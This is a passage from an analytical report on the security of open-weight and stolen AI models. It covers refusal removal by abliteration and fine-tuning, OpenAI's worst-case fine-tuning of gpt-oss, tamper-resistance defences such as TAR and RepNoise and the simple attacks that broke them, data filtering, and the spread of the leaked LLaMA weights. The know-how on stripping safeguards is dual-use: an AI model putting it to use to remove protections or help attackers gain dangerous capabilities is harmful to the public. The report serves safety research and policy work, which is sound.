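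The evidence is thinner for the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version". *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a commentary in the journal CTC Sentinel on a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models. Garraghan sells AI security and Hadley runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, so neither is disinterested, but both claims fit the laboratory results.

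The 2026 forum post *White box attacks on the best open weight model* suggests that getting an open-weight model to answer harmful questions no longer takes a research team. Its writer had worked on AI safety for little more than a month and claims to have got Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to answer such questions in "extreme detail". Nobody has reviewed the work, and a beginner would struggle to judge whether a detailed answer about weapons is correct.

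### Adding ability: the gpt-oss test

Removing a model's refusals does not give it new capabilities. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to find out how much more dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had good engineers, separate training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

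"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the researchers found that this need not reduce the model's general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a browser and a command line.

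The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, along with the other open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
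| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Much of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals. The published model scored about zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, though it may already have had much of the knowledge needed. The fine-tuned model beat the 20% that Wallace and colleagues took as a rough score for human experts. It stayed below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had made extra training data to address that weakness.

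Hacking is a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning adds ability, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. Training on 264 practice puzzles improved its results on professional ones by less than the margin of error. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and found something useful with it in 4%. Most failures had little to do with security and came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

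An attacker can also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

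### How much weight the test can bear

OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, though SecureBio, a non-profit, took part in the outside biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues openly describe the study's weaknesses. They had little training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and none measured whether a novice with the model could do anything in a laboratory. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance on them than it was.

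Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a deeper flaw in comparing a new model with those already available. If each open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the comparison, and the public eventually has a model at the "High" level without any developer having decided to release one. An absolute limit avoids this problem.

Outside researchers want broader tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats fine-tuning by a simulated attacker as necessary before any open-weight release, because ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case. It also asks developers to test other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or removing parts. OpenAI's test covered little of that range. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar demand but concedes that testing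 every kind of tampering would take too much computing power, so the sensible request is for a wider, well-chosen set of attacks.

Repeating the test on stronger models would be more useful than widening it. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems* named gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test before release, to its authors' knowledge. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reports. If that is even roughly right, we can infer very little about Kimi K3 from the hacking result for gpt-oss, because gpt-oss was limited mainly by poor general skill at long tasks, where newer models have improved most.

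### What holds a holder back

Good training data are hard to get. Wallace and colleagues combined public, internal and synthetic data but still had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. An attacker who needs a model's help because he lacks a skill will struggle to collect the data to teach it to the model.

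He also has to know whether the training worked. A hacking puzzle has a definite solution that software can check, so a model can practise on thousands of them without supervision. Biology problems seldom have solutions that can be checked this way. For one of its tests, OpenAI had 12 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer the same questions as the models to provide a baseline. Someone without such help could easily end up with a model like the ruined Qwen3-8B, which complies with every request but gets most answers wrong, and he might find out only when an experiment failed.

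Reinforcement learning takes far more computing than removing refusals, because the model has to generate many long attempts at each task. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, $1 million, the bottom of OpenAI's seven-figure range, buys 500,000 GPU-hours. That is about 170,000 times the three hours in the fine-tuning example. The attacker also needs engineers who can keep such a run stable.

None of this is much of an obstacle to a state. Its hackers already have examples of real flaws, its laboratories can check answers, and a million dollars is a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for an ordinary state operation. The obstacles are serious for a small terrorist group, which would probably do better to take the most capable model it can find and only remove the refusals.

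### From open-weight models to a stolen one

As far as is publicly known, researchers have not had the weights of a leading hosted model to experiment on, so any forecast about a stolen one has to start from the open-weight results. On refusals, those results are probably a good guide. The same weakness has appeared in models with fewer than one billion parameters and with more than 70 billion, from several companies with different training methods. It has also appeared in hosted models. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports fine-tuning DeepSeek R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune, and finds the open and closed models similarly vulnerable. The experimenters could only submit training data to the closed models, whereas a thief could change any of the weights directly.

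Refusals may be harder to remove from a stolen frontier model. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and safety training has become more elaborate since 2024. A developer could also have trained a hosted model to resist tampering without saying so. Still, a thief can make unlimited attempts in private, and no public evidence suggests that ordinary safety training comes close to withstanding them. I expect that a team able to run a stolen frontier model could also remove its refusals within days.

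A thief might not need to fine-tune the model if they can steal a version that already lacks refusals. OpenAI had such a version of o3 for its comparison, and a developer that tests its models' worst behaviour will usually have a similar one. These versions may sit on research machines, which can be less well guarded than the ones that serve customers. A developer should protect these versions at least as well as the model it sells.

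A stolen copy also lacks the provider's classifiers, so a low rate of harmful answers from the hosted service is no evidence of how the copy will behave.

The gpt-oss results understate how capable a stolen model could be, because Wallace and colleagues were trying to train skills into a model that lacked them. A thief who stole GPT-6 Astra would have its hacking skills from the start, without needing the scarce data or the million dollars of reinforcement learning that OpenAI has already paid for. Further training might add little to those skills, as it added little to gpt-oss's, because the developer had already done most of what such training can do.

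The remaining obstacles are practical. Open-weight models come with documentation and free fine-tuning software, but a stolen model may have an architecture that no public software supports. The thief would then have to write code to run the model and code to train it correctly. Fine-tuning also needs a lot of memory. If memory use grows in proportion to model size from the figures Hu and colleagues report for GPT-3, full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would take about 7 TB, and LoRA about 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. These obstacles would delay a state by a few weeks. A lone hacker would probably fail to overcome them, but he would have nearly as much trouble just running the model.

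## Weights built to resist harmful fine-tuning

Removing ordinary safety training from a copied model costs a few dollars, so some researchers have tried to build weights that resist harmful fine-tuning. They choose a capability to block, such as answering expert questions about dangerous viruses, and try to make restoring it require much more data, computation and skill. The model should stay as good as before at everything else, and fine-tuning it for harmless work should still succeed. Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights.

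No such block can be permanent, because whoever holds a copy can change every number in it. They could even replace all the numbers with random ones and train again from the start. That would take about as much computation as building a new model, so no defence can force an attacker to use more than that. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, pre-training took 1.5 million times as much computation as fine-tuning. A defence should be judged by how far it raises the computation an attacker needs within that range.

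Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, defined two measures of what an attacker gains by starting from someone else's weights:

data advantage = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights, with n examples

compute advantage = computation needed from random weights − computation needed from the released weights, to reach score p

Suppose that after fine-tuning on 100 examples of a harmful task, a released model scores 85% and a randomly initialized one scores 60%. The released weights give the attacker a 25-point advantage. A "self-destructing" model removes this advantage without deleting anything, and keeps the advantage for other tasks.

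### Simulating the attack during training

Henderson and colleagues' method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task, as an attacker would:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − α × gradient of L_harm(θₖ₋₁), for k = 1 to K

Here θ stands for the weights, α is the learning rate and L_harm is the loss on the harmful task, which the attacker wants to lower. In the outer loop, the software goes back to the original weights, θ₀, and adjusts them to make the same attack less successful while preserving the desired task:

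minimise L_desired(θ₀) − average of L_harm(θ₁), …, L_harm(θ_K)

Because of the minus sign, the developer gains whenever the simulated attacker's loss stays high.

They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to recognise each person's profession but resist being fine-tuned to recognise their gender. They changed every pronoun to "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to recognise gender from ten examples. Simulated attackers then tried 50 fine-tuning settings and did no better than if they had started with random weights. An older method, which removes information without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps protected the model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. These results were encouraging, but the blocked task was far simpler than anything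 a weapons developer would want from a model.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B, a chat model with eight billion parameters. Their method, TAR, first scrambles the model's internal response to text about the blocked subject. It then runs 750 outer steps, each with simulated attacks of up to 64 steps. The attacker's inner objective is ordinary fine-tuning on the blocked subject, and the outer objective is:

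minimise λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. L_retain is the model's usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for changes in its internal response to that text. L_TR is low when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues had first tried maximising the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues did, but the model learned to resist only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered.

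They measured the result on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The last two columns show scores on the MMLU exam, excluding the subjects closest to the blocked one.

| Blocked subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP with TAR | WMDP with TAR, after attacks (average) | MMLU, undefended | MMLU with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
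| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Each average covers 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After the same attacks, models protected by rival methods all scored above 61% in biology, close to the undefended model's score. But TAR's protection lowered the biology version's MMLU score by 12.6 points, nearly the gap between Qwen2-7B and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B on the full exam. TAR also did little to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

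Harmless fine-tuning still worked in one test. Training on economics texts raised the biology-blocked model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the whole model may deteriorate if honest users include the blocked subject in their training data, and a vaccine company would find it hard to leave biology out.

An early version of TAR failed against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on biology. Adding this attack to the simulations cut the attack's result from 58.7% to 29.7%. So developers can repair a weakness they know about, but only before they release the weights. A new attack found after release works on every existing copy.

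### How small changes overturned the claims

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that this claim was fragile in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. (Qi also led the 2023 work on removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.) The team was not hostile to the idea, since it included Henderson, who had originally proposed self-destructing models.

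The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to repeat three of the published biology attacks five times each, with the training examples in different orders. Fine-tuning software usually shuffles the examples, and their order affects the result. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% for all three. The best attempt is the right one to count because an attacker needs only one success.

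Other small changes also broke the defence:

- A gentler start to fine-tuning made the attack succeed consistently. TAR seems to work largely by making the first few steps unstable, which wrecks the attacker's copy.
- LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning, had already broken TAR in the original tests. It accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so the average hid the failure.
- Putting the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format raised the first TAR model's score from about 25% to over 45%, with no fine-tuning at all.
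- Fine-tuning on the harmless text that TAR was supposed to preserve brought back much of the blocked biology. That text could not have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had warned that high learning rates would break it, but Qi and colleagues broke it at the rates it was supposed to withstand. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

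Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these points and revised their paper. They traced the chat-format weakness to their supposedly harmless training data, which contained a good deal of text they wanted the model to forget, so they cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the weakness was gone but found that the new biology model responded badly to harmless biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a bug in widely used software had overridden their shuffling settings, so their test attacks had presented data only in orders the model had already seen in training. After fixing this, they reported consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps", and its results in the table above are averages over three different orders.

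That claim is much more believable, though it still rests on averages, and the revised paper acknowledges uneven resistance to LoRA. Qi and colleagues suggest treating such claims like the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A rating for weights would similarly have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, and report the worst result within those limits.

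The results are harder to interpret because someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in the study discussed next. A model that scores 28% is therefore doing worse than that person, which suggests that something has disrupted its answers rather than erased its knowledge.

### Removing the knowledge

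TAR's first stage is a form of unlearning, training a finished model to forget a subject. Unlearning alone resists fine-tuning poorly. One common method, RMU, reduced Llama-3-8B's biology score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average. The alternative is to remove the relevant texts before pre-training, so the model never learns the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They used a language model to list specialist terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their filter set aside any training document with at least two of those terms, about 8% of the collection. A small classifier could then check these documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Classifying them took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

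They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the main phase of 500 billion tokens, they removed every document that the word list had caught from the training data of all the filtered models. They used the classifier to restore documents only in the final phase, and only for some models. The filtering was therefore less precise than the two-stage design suggests, and presumably removed a lot of harmless biology text.

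The filtered models still matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On biology questions with the answer choices hidden, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for roughly 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted far better than models protected by unlearning, which earlier studies had usually defeated within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method. This matters to a company that fine-tunes a model for its own work and does not want to disable its safeguards.

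The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, which comes to about $70 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Even an amateur could easily afford that. Training one of these models from scratch takes about 1,800 times as many tokens, so most of the range between this attack and complete retraining remains untested. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000. The simulated attacker got the texts free, which makes the models' resistance more impressive, but a state with its own biologists would not have to pay that price either.

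Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The researchers gave the models 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of biology papers, each with its abstract, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for a question whose answer is in the abstract, but less reassuring for a capable agent that can find 50 papers, compare their methods and work out why an experiment failed.

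They also tried adding false information about the blocked subject to the training data. This did no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the vocabulary.

All these models were weak by the standards of 2025, and the researchers tested only their knowledge, using multiple-choice questions. The results don't show whether a model with a trillion parameters would infer the missing facts from the other science it had learned.

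### Newer attacks and the evidence from released models

Later studies have mostly tested a wider range of attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that the most damaging of their attacks was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that attackers would probably try easier methods before fine-tuning, such as abliteration, or writing the opening words of an answer and letting the model continue. Protected models proved vulnerable to both because the harmful knowledge remained in the weights. The paper proposes including abliteration in the simulated attacks. This extends TAR's approach and has the same main weakness, which is that the developer has to think of each attack first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete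 test, because anyone who has the model can manipulate its prompts and internal values with much less effort.

More computation may improve the simulations. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance lasted longer as they lengthened the simulated attacks from eight steps to 64, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the same strategy. But each outer step reruns the attack, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model.

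Filtering pre-training data is closer to commercial use. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned removing harmful content this way, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, no developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that open-weight developers thoroughly tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test for gpt-oss the following month. Without one, outsiders have little idea how resistant a model is, even if its developer says it filtered the data.

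### Stolen models and released models

Protection built into the weights stays with every copy, however the holder got it. Henderson and colleagues considered leaks as well as deliberate releases, and cited the spread of Meta's LLaMA. But these methods suit released models better than stolen ones. Anyone can download a released model, including people with little money and no training in biology, and an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars would stop many of them. A thief who can take a frontier model from a well-guarded company is more likely to be a state, which can pay for the data and the experts.

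The developer of a hosted model also has less reason to accept the drawbacks of these defences. It can let vetted biologists use knowledge that it withholds from the public, as Anthropic does by selling Fable and Mythos from the same weights. Filtering the training data would take that knowledge away from everyone, and a TAR-like defence might make the product noticeably worse for customers who have nothing to do with biology. Filtering would still help if nobody stole the model, because a customer can't prompt a model to reveal facts it never learned.

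### Separate versions and removable knowledge

A developer could avoid this conflict by pre-training a filtered model for general use, then training a copy further on the withheld texts for approved customers. The filtered model could run on thousands of servers, and the specialist copy on a few that are easier to guard. A thief who reached only the ordinary servers would get the filtered model.

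Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model and adding it back in a specialist version works only if adding the knowledge is much easier for the developer than for a thief. Both start from the same filtered weights, so the developer's advantage is mainly the withheld data and the skill to use them. The developer would have to guard those data almost as carefully as the specialist model. It could also no longer sell one set of weights with different safeguards, and a thief could bypass the filtering by stealing any old unfiltered copy left on a research machine.

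A provider could also keep sensitive knowledge outside the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model a database of sensitive material only when a trusted customer is using it. Filtered models can still use text supplied to them, which is a weakness in a published model but useful here. The provider can log each lookup and withdraw access at any time, and stolen weights would not include the database. But a few gigabytes of papers could be copied out of a data centre much faster than terabytes of weights, and a state could collect many of the same papers from libraries. A model's ability to answer a question from an abstract also doesn't show that a model with a database would be as useful to a biologist as one trained on the subject.

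A small add-on file, like those LoRA produces, would be even simpler to remove, but the Deep Ignorance results give some reason to doubt that one could easily hold the missing biology. Two of the four fine-tuning runs in each attack used LoRA, and the filtered models resisted them. If attackers can't easily fit the biology into such a file, the developer may struggle to do so too, and attackers may be able to copy any easy method the developer finds.

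Hacking skill is harder to separate from a model's useful abilities than dangerous knowledge of biology is. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and they found it much less effective against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking depends partly on such facts but largely on skill at programming and long tasks, which most customers pay for. TAR lowered the model's score on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, but such scores are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network. A developer could remove lists of known software flaws from the training data and still produce a model that can find new ones.

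## How leaked and released weights spread

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download the models, the largest of which had taken Meta about a million GPU-hours to train.

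### LLaMA, from research release to laptop

The link led to a torrent. People downloading a torrent get pieces of it from one another instead of from a central server, so each new downloader helps supply the next. The four models together took up about 235 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Meta sent takedown requests to sites including Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub removed a popular program for downloading the weights, but no website controlled the torrent.

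On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It stored each weight in 4 bits, which cut the file from about 13 GB to 4 GB. Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They had spent less than $500 generating 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model, and less than $100 on the fine-tuning. On 30 March, a group led by researchers at Berkeley announced Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

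| Date in 2023 | Event | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta offers LLaMA to approved researchers | $2 million to train the largest model, at $2 per GPU-hour |
| 3 March | Torrent appears on 4chan | Nothing |
| 10 March | llama.cpp | One programmer's time |
| 13 March | Alpaca | Under $600 |
| 30 March | Vicuna | $300 |
| 18 July | Meta publishes Llama 2 for anyone to download | Not comparable |

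The university teams could get LLaMA from Meta, so Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have existed without the leak. The leak gave everyone else the base model they needed to use the teams' work. Stanford took down its public demonstration of Alpaca within about a week, but it had already published the data and training code. To respect Meta's licence, Vicuna's developers published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these differences to LLaMA's weights, which almost anyone could do with the torrent available.

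The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread, but weak evidence of how much harm a leak does, because the model was weak at hacking and even weaker at chemistry by the standards of 2026. Llama 2 also replaced it within five months, after which few people had reason to look for the leaked files.

### How one copy becomes thousands

Open-weight models now spread in much the same way, except that the developer makes the first upload. Other people copy the files to their own pages and servers. Volunteers quantise them, usually within days, so that they fit on cheaper machines. Others fine-tune the model for a language, a trade or a hobby and publish the result, which other people can then modify.

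Some also merge models, which takes no training at all. If two people have fine-tuned the same base model, a third can combine their changes, weight by weight:

merged = base + a × (version A − base) + b × (version B − base)

The numbers a and b set how much of each version to include. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in version A and 0.47 in version B. If a and b are both 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. Merged models are unpredictable and often poor, but an ordinary computer can produce one in minutes, so people make many and keep the best. If version A no longer refuses harmful requests, the merged model may not refuse them either, even if the person who made it only wanted version A's skill at writing fiction.

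Meta counted more than 85,000 models derived from Llama on Hugging Face in December 2024, and Alibaba counted more than 100,000 derived from Qwen in April 2025. Both totals have almost certainly grown since. More recently, CBS News found 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated", a term for versions with their refusals removed. That search misses any model whose maker called it "uncensored" or didn't mention the change.

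A merged, renamed and quantised model may be four or five steps from the original, and the people who make each change don't have to record which model they started from. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights that is discussed below, accepts that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### When a thief keeps the copy

A stolen model spreads only if somebody who holds it wants it to. Whoever leaked LLaMA gave it away, as did whoever released the Mistral model in early 2024. A spy agency that did the same would lose most of what it had gained from the theft. The table shows what each kind of holder would most likely do. These predictions are based on motive, because there are no public cases of a stolen frontier model.

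| Holder | Likely use | Who could misuse the model | Effect on competition | Would the developer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Keep it for its own agencies and favoured companies | That state | A rival country catches up quietly | Probably not |
| Rival company | Study it, or use it to train a product | The company's staff, perhaps its customers | The developer loses its lead to one competitor | Perhaps, if the product resembles the original |
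| Criminal group | Demand a ransom, sell copies or use it for crime | The group and its buyers | Small at first | Yes, if there is a ransom demand |
| Activist or angry employee | Publish it | Everyone | Anyone can run it or sell access | Almost certainly |

Publishing stolen weights creates the greatest risk of misuse by terrorists and petty criminals, because it gives the model to people who could never have stolen it themselves. Publication is also the easiest outcome to detect, and the developer has to know about a theft before it can warn software companies, tell the government what the model can do and give defenders its newest tools.

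When a state steals a model in secret, far fewer people get access to it, but they are more capable. In a post published by Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei argued that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. He was writing about models that states build themselves, but a stolen model used in the same way would be just as dangerous, and whether China also publishes open-weight models would make no difference.

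Selling copies of the weights limits who has them at first, but it tends to lead to publication. Each buyer can resell the file, so the price falls as copies spread, until someone has little to lose by giving it away. A seller who understands this will charge the first buyer a great deal or, like the model's developer, sell access to the model instead of the files.

### The marginal-risk test

When a developer considers publishing a model deliberately, the usual way to judge the danger is to ask how much the release would add to what people can already do:

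marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk, because books and videos already explain it. Judging models by the risk they add keeps regulators from blaming open-weight models for dangers that would exist anyway.

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied this test to powerful models with widely available weights. It asked what risks these models add beyond those of hosted models and older technology such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models available then or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

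That was a sensible answer in 2024, when the best open-weight models could do little that a patient person with a search engine could not. The test gives less clear answers now because the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. For example, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model in September 2026 could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu's release therefore added no new ability compared with Mythos Preview, but only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April, and for everyone else the addition was large. The right comparison for misuse is with what a likely attacker could already get, which excludes any model whose provider would have refused him access.

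Comparing each release with the previous one also lets danger build up in small steps, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they tested gpt-oss. Setting NTIA's thresholds would, in principle, address this.

### The dispute of July 2026

According to PPC Land, reports emerged in July 2026 that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare reported that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, which might cover open weights. On 24 July, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published an open letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

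The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later. The software developer Simon Willison put the number at 235 in early August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although they mostly sell hosted models.

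Amodei wrote that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. The two sides therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested, and disagree mainly about safety.

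**Research.** The signatories argue that open weights let many more people examine how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights. The signatories are right that open weights help research, since most of the experiments on fine-tuning and tamper resistance described above would have been impossible without them. But those experiments mostly found that safeguards fail. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and on the evidence so far he is right about safeguards in the weights.

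A company with its own copy of a model can switch suppliers, keep its data in-house and avoid paying frontier prices for simple work. Amodei accepts nearly all of this. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that runs on other people's models, so they benefit from cheap models, which hurt Anthropic's business. These interests don't settle who is right, but they are worth remembering when a company describes its position as a matter of principle.

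**Defence.** The signatories' best example comes from Hugging Face. After hosted models blocked its investigation of the July break-in, the company's staff ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

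ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues from this case that most countries should build their cyber defence on open models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing covered about 150 approved organisations, Hugging Face was not one of them, and nobody can predict who will be attacked next. That is a serious objection to relying on vetted access alone. But a hosted model with fewer refusals would also have read the log, and Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Only the second benefit, keeping the log on its own systems, required a private copy.

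Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

A test from October 2026 supports the critic. Firefox's programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the study). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by shipping fixes sooner or publishing the code later, but a hospital with old equipment can't do either.

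Amodei's strongest example of misuse comes from biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. More open models would not shorten that delay, which comes from factories and clinical trials.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or hosted. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei has the better argument on this point, because nobody can recall weights, so a regulator who waits for demonstrated harm will act after the harmful model has spread. The signatories' rule is reasonable for most products, such as cars, because a company can recall faulty ones.

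His own proposal has two weaknesses. Ordinary tests miss what fine-tuning can later bring out, and, as he says, the tests would have to be global, which means persuading China to take part.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding how long ago hosted models first reached the best open-weight model's score on a test. The measured lag varies with the test used.

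| Measured by | Date | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
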